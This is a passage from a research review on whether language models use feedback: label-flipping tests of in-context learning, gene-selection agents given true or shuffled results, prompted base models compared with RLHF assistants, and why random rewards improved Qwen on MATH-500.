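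This approach needs no feedback rounds on the new task, but it depends on feedback from the 4,200 training runs used to build the graph. Eureka's four rounds of revision need 64 extra runs per task, so if every run uses the same compute, the graph takes less compute overall only after about 66 new tasks. The graph also covers only components that appeared in the earlier tasks. A robot that has to handle liquids or soft materials would need new components and more training runs.

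## Do language models use the feedback in their prompts?

ICPL never retrains GPT-4, so a person's choices can affect later reward programs only through in-context learning, in which a model uses information in the prompt to do a task while its weights stay fixed. If GPT-4 would do just as well with the "good" and "bad" labels swapped, any improvement comes from making more attempts rather than from the person's choices.

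### Random and flipped labels

The first large tests used ordinary classification tasks. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 worked examples, such as sentences marked positive or negative, followed by a new item to classify. Replacing every label with a random one usually lowered performance by less than 5 percentage points across 26 datasets, in models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. Examples with random labels still worked better than no examples.

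Other changes to the examples hurt performance more. Taking the example sentences from unrelated text lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the setups tested. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points for models that predict the label directly. The models therefore used the examples mainly to identify the kind of text and labels involved, and got the answers from their priors.

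*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) describes a harder test in which researchers flipped the labels in the prompt, so positive examples were labeled "negative" and vice versa. The correct answers to the test questions stayed the same. A model that follows its prompt should therefore score below 50%, while one that relies on its prior should stay above 50%. Small models' scores barely changed, and even the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance. But text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed every answer it gave with the correct labels, so it mostly followed the examples that contradicted its prior.

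Instruction training made Google's PaLM models better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", but less likely to follow flipped ones. With every label flipped, the instruction-trained models' accuracy never fell below chance, while the original models' accuracy fell as low as 31%. This could be a problem for feedback systems, which usually use instruction-trained models. It isn't a general rule, though, because text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels despite its instruction training.

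Model size also doesn't sharply separate models that use the labels in their prompts from models that don't. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that flipping the labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models perform significantly worse on tasks where they had done better than guessing.

Examples can also influence a model through their subject matter. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, gave GPT-J sets of news articles with the same sequence of labels but different topics. The model gave the label "business" an average probability of 34% after articles that leaned towards business, and 25% after articles about world affairs. Similarly, a reward program in a prompt could change the next program the model writes, even if the model ignored the label saying that people liked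 the first one.

### Choosing genes with true and false results

The labels in these tests came from a dataset, whereas feedback judges the model's own choices. The largest experiments on feedback of this kind come from biology. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (Roohani, Lee and colleagues, 2024) had a language model choose genes to alter in cells, see the results and choose again. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system did 21% better on average than Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next experiments. But this advantage could have come from what Claude had learned about genes in pretraining.

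*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* tests this by giving the same agent either true or shuffled results. In each of five rounds, the agent chose 128 genes from a list of more than 18,000. The researchers then looked up the results for those genes in existing data and added them to the agent's prompt. A gene counted as a hit if altering it had a large enough effect, for example on the production of an immune protein in the IL2 dataset. In the shuffled version, the researchers shuffled both the measurements and the hit labels. The table gives the average number of hits over five runs.

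| Model | Results in prompt | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez | Sanchez Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | True | 59.4 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 31.6 | 51.8 |
| | Shuffled | 57.6 | 79.4 | 42.0 | 33.8 | 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | True | 39.4 | 44.0 | 32.4 | 23.2 | 43.6 |
| | Shuffled | 37.0 | 51.0 | 31.6 | 30.8 | 45.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | True | 33.2 | 26.2 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 26.0 |
| | Shuffled | 29.0 | 32.4 | 29.0 | 24.2 | 35.4 |

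The models did better with true results in only six of the 15 comparisons. On average across the datasets, all three models found slightly more hits with false results than with true ones. Claude averaged 54.1 hits with false results and 53.1 with true ones.

The Claude results are the most informative, because the two small models often performed near or below chance and may have been too weak at the task to use any information. Choosing 640 genes at random would find at most about 23 hits on IL2 and 33 on IFNG, and Claude found more than twice as many on both. Claude clearly had a useful prior, but giving it true results did not improve on that prior.

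The results did contain useful information, at least on IL2, where a standard statistical method found 147.8 hits using the small language models' internal representations of the genes. It found only 22 to 30 hits on each of the other four datasets.

### Newer models gain from true results

Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?*, reached the opposite conclusion with a newer Claude model and different data. Their agents searched a library of about 8,000 genes for those that affect a chosen feature of a cell's appearance under a microscope, picking 100 genes in each of ten rounds. The researchers used ten features and ran each version ten times per feature.

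| Results in prompt | Hits, Sonnet 4.5 | Hits, Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| Shuffled within each round | not tested | 18.4 |
| True | 21.8 | 29.3 |
| True, with extra measurements and a list of hypotheses | not tested | 31.4 |

Random choice found 11.0 hits. True results raised Sonnet 4.6's total by 44%, with gains on all ten features. In its logs, Sonnet tested the other members of a group of proteins that work together after finding one hit in the group, which may explain the gains. False results led it to test the wrong groups, and on the three hardest features it found 26% to 41% fewer hits than with no results.

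The software counted which opening letters were most common among the names of the hits and put the counts in the prompt. Related genes often have similar names, so this ordinary code did part of the pattern-finding for the model. The results were also cleaner than a real laboratory would produce, because each gene had a fixed outcome from an existing dataset.

Sonnet 4.5 gained only 1.7 hits, which was not statistically significant. It may have interpreted the results correctly but failed to act on them. With true results in its prompt, 45% of the genes it proposed were not in the library, compared with 9% for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.5's missing genes were real and often belonged to the right families, but the software replaced many of them with random genes. Sonnet 4.6 may also be better at biology or at handling long prompts, so we can't attribute its whole gain to proposing fewer genes outside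 the library.

*Biology-in-the-loop* extends the test to five models from different developers. The agents again chose 100 genes in each of ten rounds, this time on 20 sets of experiments that used CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. Both versions of the prompt listed the genes already tested, but only one marked the hits. A score of 1 means a model did no better than random choice.

| Model | With hit labels | Without hit labels | Share of advantage over chance kept |
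|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 91% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 86% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 80% |

All five models did worse without the labels, though each kept at least 80% of its advantage over random choice. They used the feedback, but their priors mattered much more. The five drops are not independent evidence, because all the models were tested on the same 20 sets of experiments.

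The researchers also trained a small network on 1,349 earlier sets of experiments to choose genes using the results so far. In one example, giving the network the labels for the first 300 genes raised its hits in the next 100 from 7 to 11. The network scored 4.83 over the whole benchmark, slightly above Gemini. The best combination, in which Gemini chose for three rounds and the network for the other seven, scored 5.67. Gemini had started well and then slowed down, so it probably missed useful patterns in the results, although the network also had the advantage of training on similar experiments.

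### One recommendation or many

A model might use feedback once and gain little from seeing more. *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (Zeng and Luo, 2026) tested this on 36 datasets of mutated proteins. Claude Opus 5 adjusted the settings of a separate program that predicts how well each protein works. The program started with 96 measurements and received 96 more in each of six rounds.

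In one version, Opus 5 received a new report on the program's accuracy and errors every round and could revise the settings, including the rule for choosing which proteins to measure next. In the other, it made one recommendation, in the first round, and the program kept those settings while retraining on new data. Repeated feedback changed the score for ranking proteins by −0.011 (95% confidence interval −0.028 to 0.007). Replacing the detailed report with a single number changed the average score by only 0.0006.

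Repeated feedback therefore seems unlikely to help much in this setup. For comparison, Opus 5's changes to the program raised the same score by 0.043 over the default settings when the next measurements were random. The interval also includes some harm from repeated feedback, so the experiment does not show that the two versions are equivalent. It also can't show that feedback is useless, because the single recommendation already used a report on the first 96 measurements. Zeng and Luo did not compare one recommendation with several in the versions where Opus 5's edits helped most.

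### Comments that point to the answer

Feedback in words can be easier to use than a list of results. In a lie-detection experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, GPT-3 made initial guesses about 102 Diplomacy conversations. GPT-4 commented on those guesses and used its comments to revise them. The revised guesses had a 39% higher F1 score for lies than GPT-4's unaided guesses. F1 penalises both missed lies and false alarms.

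The content of the comments mattered, since GPT-4 did worse with comments meant for other conversations. A second round of comments did not help significantly, much as in the protein experiment. GPT-4 wrote its comments without knowing the true answers, so they gave it more reasoning about the conversation rather than new facts.

This task is less demanding for a model than choosing genes. One comment identified a specific message that GPT-3 had missed and explained why it might be a lie. The model revising the guesses only had to accept or reject that suggestion, whereas the gene-choosing agents had to find a pattern among hundreds of results. ICPL's prompt is more like the comment than like those results, since it tells GPT-4 to build on the winning program. A model could therefore do badly with experimental results and still follow a person's choice of reward program.

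### Why the gene experiments disagree

Part of the explanation is that the models got stronger. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained nothing from true results, Sonnet 4.5 gained a little and Sonnet 4.6 gained a lot, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was tested on a different task. But the five models in the CRISPR experiment all gained almost the same amount, between 0.28 and 0.35, even though Gemini's score without labels was nearly twice Qwen's. So among recent models, being better at the task doesn't necessarily mean using feedback better.

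The strength of the prior may explain why the gain was 44% in the microscope experiment and only 8% to 14% in the CRISPR one. Without results, Sonnet 4.6 found 1.9 times as many hits as random choice, compared with 2.3 to 4.4 times for the CRISPR models, so it had more left to learn. It could also test an eighth of its library, compared with about 5% in the CRISPR experiment, which gave it more chances to find the rest of a promising group.

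The number of rounds can't explain that difference, because both experiments used ten rounds of 100 genes. Having only five rounds could have contributed to the earlier null result, though, because only four sets of choices came after any feedback, and in the experiment by Wainrib and colleagues the benefit grew as results accumulated.

The choice between shuffling and removing labels doesn't explain the split either. Since false results can do harm, shuffling should produce a larger gap than removal. For Sonnet 4.6, true results added 10.9 hits compared with shuffled results and 8.9 compared with none. The experiment that found no gap used shuffling, which makes its result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet stronger evidence that the model made little use of the feedback. With five runs per dataset, the researchers could hardly have missed a 44% gain, or about 24 extra hits per dataset, but they could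 have missed a gain of 8% to 14%, or four to eight hits.

### The missing test with people

Most of this feedback comes from experiments rather than people. A measurement can give a model information that its training data did not contain. A person's preference may be more predictable, in which case the feedback adds little, or it may be inconsistent and hard to learn from. The gains from laboratory results therefore may not carry over to human preferences.

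Some experiments do put human feedback into prompts. Banerjee and colleagues had both GPT-4 and three expert Diplomacy players comment on GPT-3's guesses, but they shuffled only GPT-4's comments. In *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models* (Lin, Lubis and colleagues, 2025), a medical expert comments on ten conversations per round, and a language model uses the comments to rewrite a chatbot's instructions. The paper's baselines are other ways of improving prompts, so they don't show how much the content of the expert's comments matters.

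No published experiment seems to have attached real users' preferences to the wrong outputs and measured what the model writes next. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run with a system like ICPL. A person would choose the best and worst videos as usual, and the software would secretly send GPT-4 either those choices or two random ones. Other people would compare the final robots from many runs of each kind. A third set of runs with no preference labels would show how much of any difference came from the harm done by false labels.

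## How much of an aligned assistant can prompting get from a base model?

Given a question, a base model may answer it, repeat it, or add more questions, since documents can plausibly continue in any of these ways. A prompt can show the model that an answer should come next. A well-prompted base model therefore serves as the zero-shot baseline for RLHF, because it shows what the prior can do before anyone judges the outputs. The term "zero-shot" is slightly loose, since most of these prompts contain a few example answers. These examples are human demonstrations, not feedback. To find out what feedback adds, we need to compare a prompted model with one trained on demonstrations and one trained on preferences.

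### What the early papers measured

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built all three kinds of model for writing summaries. They filled the prompted model's context with example texts and good summaries. The demonstration-trained model learned from about 120,000 Reddit posts whose writers had added their own summaries. The preference-trained model started from the demonstration-trained one and learned from nearly 65,000 human comparisons.

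On Reddit posts, people preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the writers' own 61% of the time. A demonstration-trained model ten times as large managed 43%. The researchers also tested the models on news articles, where labellers rated each summary from 1 to 7:

| Summaries of news articles | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted with news examples | 142 | 4.60 |
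| Trained on Reddit demonstrations | 127 | 4.41 |
| Then trained on Reddit preferences | 175 | 5.25 |
| Trained on news demonstrations | 300 | 5.40 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The first four rows use models with 6.7 billion parameters. Prompting did slightly better than training on demonstrations from the wrong kind of text, and preference training did clearly better than both. Some of preference training's lead comes from length, since labellers liked longer summaries so much that copying the first three sentences beat every model in the table. By the paper's estimates of how scores rise with length, its lead of 0.65 over the prompted model would shrink to between 0.36 and 0.55 if the summaries were equally long.

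Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, prompted models to act as a general assistant with 14 invented conversations, 4,600 words in total, in which the assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the prompt without optimising it. None of the conversations shows the assistant resisting a harmful request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour, and the prompt made their text less toxic. In human comparisons, a prompt with only one conversation seemed to do worse. These comparisons did not include a preference-trained assistant, so the results show that prompting works but not how close it comes to RLHF.

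Ouyang and colleagues made the fuller comparison with GPT-3. Labellers ranked InstructGPT first, then the model trained on demonstrations, then prompted GPT-3, then plain GPT-3. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, InstructGPT's 85% win rate against plain GPT-3 corresponds to a score difference of $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.73$, and its 71% against prompted GPT-3 to a difference of 0.90. By this estimate, the prompt closed about half of the gap between plain GPT-3 and InstructGPT, although the margins of error allow roughly 30% to 60%. Training GPT-3 on about a million examples from public language benchmarks improved it only about as much as the prompt did.

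Many of the test requests came from people using earlier versions of InstructGPT, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The team also tested models on requests written for GPT-3, and their ranking changed little, but that test did not include prompted GPT-3.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If a short prompt can close half the gap, alignment training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) calls this the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. If this is right, a few examples should be enough to align a model.

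Zhou and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training LLaMA, a base model with 65 billion parameters, on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning or a reward model. They took 750 examples from online forums and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. Crowd workers compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 requests. The workers judged LIMA's answer at least as good as the other assistant's 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

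These percentages include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer outright 57% of the time. The assistants also started from different base models. LIMA may have beaten DaVinci003 because LLaMA was a better starting point, or because LIMA's examples were better than OpenAI's training data. Alpaca is a better comparison because it started from the same LLaMA model. It was trained on 52,000 examples, but people tended to prefer LIMA, which suggests that the quality and variety of demonstrations matter more than their number.

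Only 13 of LIMA's thousand examples involved harmful requests, and the model responded safely to just six of ten test requests with malicious intent. Adding 30 multi-turn dialogues also greatly improved its conversations. These shortcomings are compatible with the hypothesis if LIMA already had the relevant abilities and needed only a few more examples to use them.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, prompted base models without any further training. Their method, URIAL, adds about 1,000 tokens before each request, containing a description of a good assistant and three example answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT judged the answers to 1,000 requests, scoring each from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

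| Base model | Plain template | URIAL prompt | Developer's trained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

On the smallest model, URIAL closed 91% of the gap between a plain template and the trained assistant. Ordinary examples with short, plain answers closed only 18%, so most of the gain depended on how the example answers were written. URIAL's largest win was over the Mistral assistant, which was trained only on demonstrations, while the two Llama assistants were trained on both demonstrations and preferences. That win is therefore not evidence about whether prompting can replace preference training.

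Lin and colleagues also looked for the effects of training token by token. They had Llama-2's trained assistant write an answer, then checked which token the base model ranked most likely at each position. The base model's top choice matched the assistant's token 77.7% of the time, and the assistant's token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the larger differences involved stylistic or cautionary words, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model already favoured the key word "Chihuahua".

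The 77.7% token agreement is good evidence that the base model had learned the facts, but it understates how much training changed the behaviour. At each position, the base model was given everything the assistant had written so far. Writing on its own, it might have diverged after the first few words. If each token matched independently with a probability of 77.7%, the base model would reproduce a ten-token passage only about 8% of the time. Changing a single token can also turn help with a crime into a refusal.

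### Where prompting falls short

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more base models. They used MT-Bench, where each conversation has a request and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the model's answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, trained | Second answer, URIAL | Second answer, trained |
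|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Across the paper's nine model pairs, the prompted base models trailed by an average of 0.84 points on the first answer and 2.04 on the second. They won on the first answer only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B v0.1, the same two models on which URIAL had originally beaten training. *RIDE* (2025) reports that prompting with better-chosen examples also won on three datasets, but again on Mistral-7B v0.1.

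URIAL's early success seems partly due to the weakness of the trained assistants it was compared with. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the prompted 70-billion-parameter base model's first-answer score rose by 0.10, while the trained assistant's rose by 1.59. Either developers got much better at training assistants, or URIAL's fixed prompt failed to bring out what the newer base model could do.

Part of the prompt's apparent effect came from the sampling settings. URIAL always picks the most likely next token and penalises repetition. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored about 6.5, compared with 7.0 for URIAL and 8.06 for the trained assistant. The examples therefore closed only about 30% of the gap between that baseline and the trained assistant. The trained assistant did well under a wide range of settings, so training also removes the need for careful sampling.

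Base models are also sensitive to the format of the prompt. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) found that, in experiments where models choose between options, base models put about 90% of their probability on valid choices when prompts ended with a structured pattern to complete, but below 10% when the endings were unstructured. A researcher who used unstructured endings could easily mistake a formatting problem for a lack of ability.

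Better examples close part of the gap between base models and trained assistants. URIAL's second answers are poor partly because its prompt shows only single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues added examples with two exchanges, they closed roughly half of the second-answer gap for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B v0.2. Adding three selected examples to the original prompt raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-answer score from 6.95 to 7.81, not far below the trained assistant's 8.27. However, the team chose those examples by their effect on MT-Bench scores, so the result may not carry over to other requests. Without this selection, adding more examples stopped helping after 10 to 30.

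The examples seem to work mainly by showing what a good answer looks like. Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.83 when given only the three answers without their questions, almost the same as with the full examples. When the answers were paired with the wrong questions, it scored 5.69, below the 6.25 it scored with no examples. In the classification tasks of Min and colleagues, by contrast, random labels hurt performance only a little.

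Whether these results refute the hypothesis depends on what "superficial" means. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have used the word for at least three things: training on few examples, changing few parameters, and prompting without any training. It proposes a definition based on algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For an assistant, this suggests asking how little information a developer must add to a base model to reach a given score.

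By that standard, URIAL's 671-word prompt is tiny, at around 4 kilobytes, but InstructGPT's preference data are small too. Even if labellers had ranked nine answers to each of the 33,000 prompts, the rankings would contain only about 76 kilobytes of information. So preference training can be superficial in this sense and still change a model's behaviour a great deal. Developers need to know whether a prompt can supply the same information, and on newer models it has not fully done so.

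### What preferences add to demonstrations

The trained assistants in these tests had usually learned from many demonstrations as well as from preferences, so their lead over prompting does not measure the value of feedback. When Zhao and colleagues used the same high-quality examples for prompting and for demonstration training, the two methods scored almost the same on first answers, but training did clearly better on second answers.

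InstructGPT gives a more direct measure. Labellers preferred it to the version of GPT-3 trained on demonstrations about 73% of the time, and to prompted GPT-3 about as often. This suggests that training on demonstrations added much less to a good prompt than training on preferences added to demonstrations.

The preference-trained model received more human input, rankings as well as demonstrations, so the comparison does not show that preferences are a better use of labellers' time. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own work. Their comparisons took thousands of hours to collect, and they could not afford to have labellers spend the same time writing better demonstrations. Their demonstration-trained model learned instead from summaries that Reddit users had written for free.

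Preferences can train a model to give better answers than people write, because people can recognise a better answer than they would have written. More demonstrations of the same quality would only train it to imitate them. After correcting for length, readers preferred the larger preference-trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that crowd workers preferred their assistant's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time, though they warn against reading too much into this.

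Much of this improvement may still come from selecting answers the model could already write. Stiennon and colleagues also sampled many summaries from the demonstration-trained model and kept the one that scored highest under the reward model, which was trained on human comparisons. At the same average reward, people judged these summaries about as good as those from reinforcement learning.

Bai's team trained an assistant on preferences without a separate demonstration stage. They began with context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. People in earlier Anthropic tests preferred the prompted model to its distilled version only 53% of the time, so distillation keeps most of the prompt's benefit. *Constitutional AI* (2022) later dropped this step and started from the base model, because reinforcement learning improved the assistant much more than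 distillation did. A good prompt can therefore replace some preference training, but preference training can replace the prompt more fully.

On standard tests of knowledge and reading, preference training did not seem to add much ability. Bai and colleagues found that their two largest assistants beat the base models when the prompt contained no examples, but only matched them when it contained some. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well, because the base models could already use these abilities with examples, and training made them available without examples.

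Behaviour changed more, and not always for the better. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained models on general-purpose human preferences and tested them on toxicity, stereotypes, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy. They found that RLHF did not automatically make models more trustworthy and often made them less so. We would not expect this harm if preference training only brought out a single "good assistant" already present in the base model.

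Two other teams report improvements in truthfulness. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT invented information in 21% of answers that should have relied only on the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Bai's large assistants also improved on a truthfulness test, and the improvement grew with model size. Such gains may depend on what labellers can check. Bai's team told crowd workers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers containing web links that did not work. Feedback like this rewards answers that look well supported, whether or not they are true.

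### Earlier feedback inside the baseline

Human feedback affects prompted baselines in several ways, even though these baselines are meant to show what the prior can do without it. One way is through the choice of prompt. For InstructGPT's GPT-3 baseline, two researchers each spent an hour writing candidate prompts, and the team kept the one that scored highest with a reward model trained on human rankings. The team also used reward model scores to choose the final version of its other baseline, a model trained on demonstrations. Both baselines therefore used some of the feedback whose value they were meant to show.

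URIAL's prompt has a similar history. Lin and colleagues took its general instructions from Llama-2's trained assistant and modelled its answers on ChatGPT's lists and friendly summaries, a style they think ChatGPT learned from human feedback. Plain examples closed only 18% of the gap on Llama-2-7B, while URIAL closed 91%, so this borrowed style may account for much of the result. LIMA also used feedback, since its Stack Exchange answers needed a score of at least 10 from reader votes. Someone with no access to earlier feedback could still have written good examples, but would have had to guess what people like.

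Pretraining data can also reflect human feedback, because chatbot answers are now common on the web and many come from models trained on human preferences. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that we cannot rule out such text in the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. It treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean alternative, comparing it to steel made before the first atomic tests, which has no radioactive contamination.

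There seems to be no good measurement of how much chatbot text in the pretraining data helps prompting. Mistral-7B v0.2's score of 6.5 without any examples is consistent with training on many chatbot conversations, but the many questions and answers on ordinary forums could also explain it. A direct test would pretrain the same model twice, once with chatbot text and instruction data removed, and give both versions the same prompt. GPT-3 and the 52-billion-parameter model of Askell and colleagues both predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and both became usable assistants with a prompt. Prompting can therefore work without chatbot answers in the pretraining data, though they may make it work better.

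Older web data also contain human judgements, in the form of votes and corrections. Askell's team trained a preference model on rankings from Stack Exchange and Reddit and on reverted vandalism from Wikipedia before showing it any task-specific labels. Large models trained this way needed significantly fewer new labels to reach the same accuracy as those without this step. In that experiment, judgements people made for other purposes replaced some of the labels a developer would otherwise have had to buy.

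The effect is much larger when a "zero-shot" baseline uses a chat model, because its developer has already trained it on human preferences. For example, on MT-Bench, base GPT-4 with URIAL's prompt averaged 6.50 over both answers, and ordinary GPT-4 averaged 8.99. Anyone who uses ordinary GPT-4 as a no-feedback baseline counts this 2.49-point difference as part of the prior. We can't attribute all of it to feedback, because it also includes the effect of demonstrations and of URIAL's weakness on follow-up requests. MT-Bench also tests conversation, and the difference could be smaller for a task such as writing reward code, where ICPL's open-loop runs used a chat version of GPT-4.

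Whether this is a flaw depends on what the baseline is for. A company deciding whether to buy more labels should start from the best model it can get, even if that model has already learned from human feedback, because that feedback costs nothing extra. But if we want to know whether assistants could do without human feedback altogether, using the same baseline means crediting the prior with earlier labellers' work.

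## Why can random rewards improve a language model?

Random-reward controls, which reinforce outputs chosen at random, are the cleanest test of what training can achieve with the prior alone. Researchers have run them mainly on mathematics problems, where a program normally checks the model's final answer against an answer key, without human labels. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about human feedback.

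### Training on checkable answers

Most of these experiments use GRPO, which samples a group of solutions to each problem, typically 16. A solution with the right final answer gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0. GRPO then compares each solution's reward $r_i$ with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four of the 16 solutions are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution has an advantage $A_i$ of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes the tokens in solutions with positive advantages more likely and those in solutions with negative advantages less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

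Random rewards push right solutions up and down equally on average, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero. When a fairly good model writes mostly right solutions, most of the rewarded ones are right, but so are most of the penalised ones. The high share of right solutions among those rewarded therefore doesn't explain the gains.

### Coin tosses that nearly matched the answer key

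In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, with several kinds of reward. The model initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
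| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| An answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Random rewards raised accuracy more slowly than the other rewards. Even when each solution had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward, accuracy eventually rose by a similar amount. But Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse.

Much of Qwen's gain seems to come from its existing habit of writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, 65% of its solutions contained code, although it could not run the code and wrote what the output might be. Solutions with code were right 61% of the time, and those without it 28%. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to about 96%. Shao and colleagues then produced the habit without training, by making every solution start with a sentence about using Python. This raised accuracy by 15 points, about 70% of the gain from random rewards.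 The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so reinforcing a common habit helps only if the habit makes the model more accurate.

### Does the update rule favour common habits?

Shao and colleagues suspect that random rewards help because of clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far a token's probability can move between one batch of samples and the next. In their experiments, the limit was 20% in either direction. Once a token's probability has risen by more than that, clipping blocks rewards from raising it further but still lets penalties lower it, so updates lower it on average. Once it has fallen by more than 20%, updates raise it on average.

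A token that starts at a probability of 2% reaches its upper limit at 2.4%. For one that starts at 85%, the limit would be 102%. Since a probability can't exceed 100%, this token never gets the downward push, but it can still get the upward one. Over many updates, this could make common choices even more common.

When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer helped on average. But some of the unclipped runs still did well, and two of the three ways of removing clipping also cut the number of updates to one eighth.

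Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, repeated the test on the same model and got nearly the opposite result. Runs without clipping often improved, and some with clipping got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that its contribution to each update was at least 17 times smaller than the rest. The calculation doesn't rule out the clipping explanation, because large random pushes partly cancel over thousands of updates while small consistent ones add up. The successful unclipped runs are stronger evidence because they show that a model can improve without clipping. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues still offer clipping as the explanation, but add that such gains on Qwen need not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

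### Had the model seen the problems before?

Random rewards might instead help a model recall answers from its pretraining data. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly without seeing their endings. It reproduced none of the endings of problems published after its release.

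Wu and colleagues then generated long calculations with random numbers, which Qwen could not have memorised. The answers often had many decimal places, so the reward depended on how close the model came to the correct value. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most a small gain on five-step calculations, which faded on ten-step ones.

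This is good evidence that memorisation inflated the MATH-500 result. It doesn't show that memorisation was the only cause, because long calculations differ from competition problems in other ways, so habits that help with one may not help with the other.

Evidence from inside the model also supports the memory explanation. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, tracked the probability Qwen assigned to different parts of the text while they trained it to give wrong answers. The MATH-500 answers became more probable even as the text as a whole became less so. In Llama and OLMo, both became less probable. Yan and colleagues could also raise or lower Qwen's accuracy on the contaminated problems by changing the strength of certain neurons' signals. However, they treated every problem that Qwen got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. Some of those improvements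 could instead have come from better formatting, which is how they explain a small gain on a newer, uncontaminated benchmark. On that benchmark, the same problems improved whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random.

### Does it help to start with a better model?

Chen and colleagues argue that a model benefits from random rewards if it is already good at the task. As evidence that contamination is not the full explanation, they report that a strong Llama model, trained on the outputs of a better reasoning model, gained about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve, although it may have seen the test problems too. So contamination was not enough to produce a gain in their experiments. It could still have been necessary, since the Llama model's base and teacher had both seen MATH-500 problems. Shao and colleagues did find a gain for the small Qwen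 model, but only after 100 steps.

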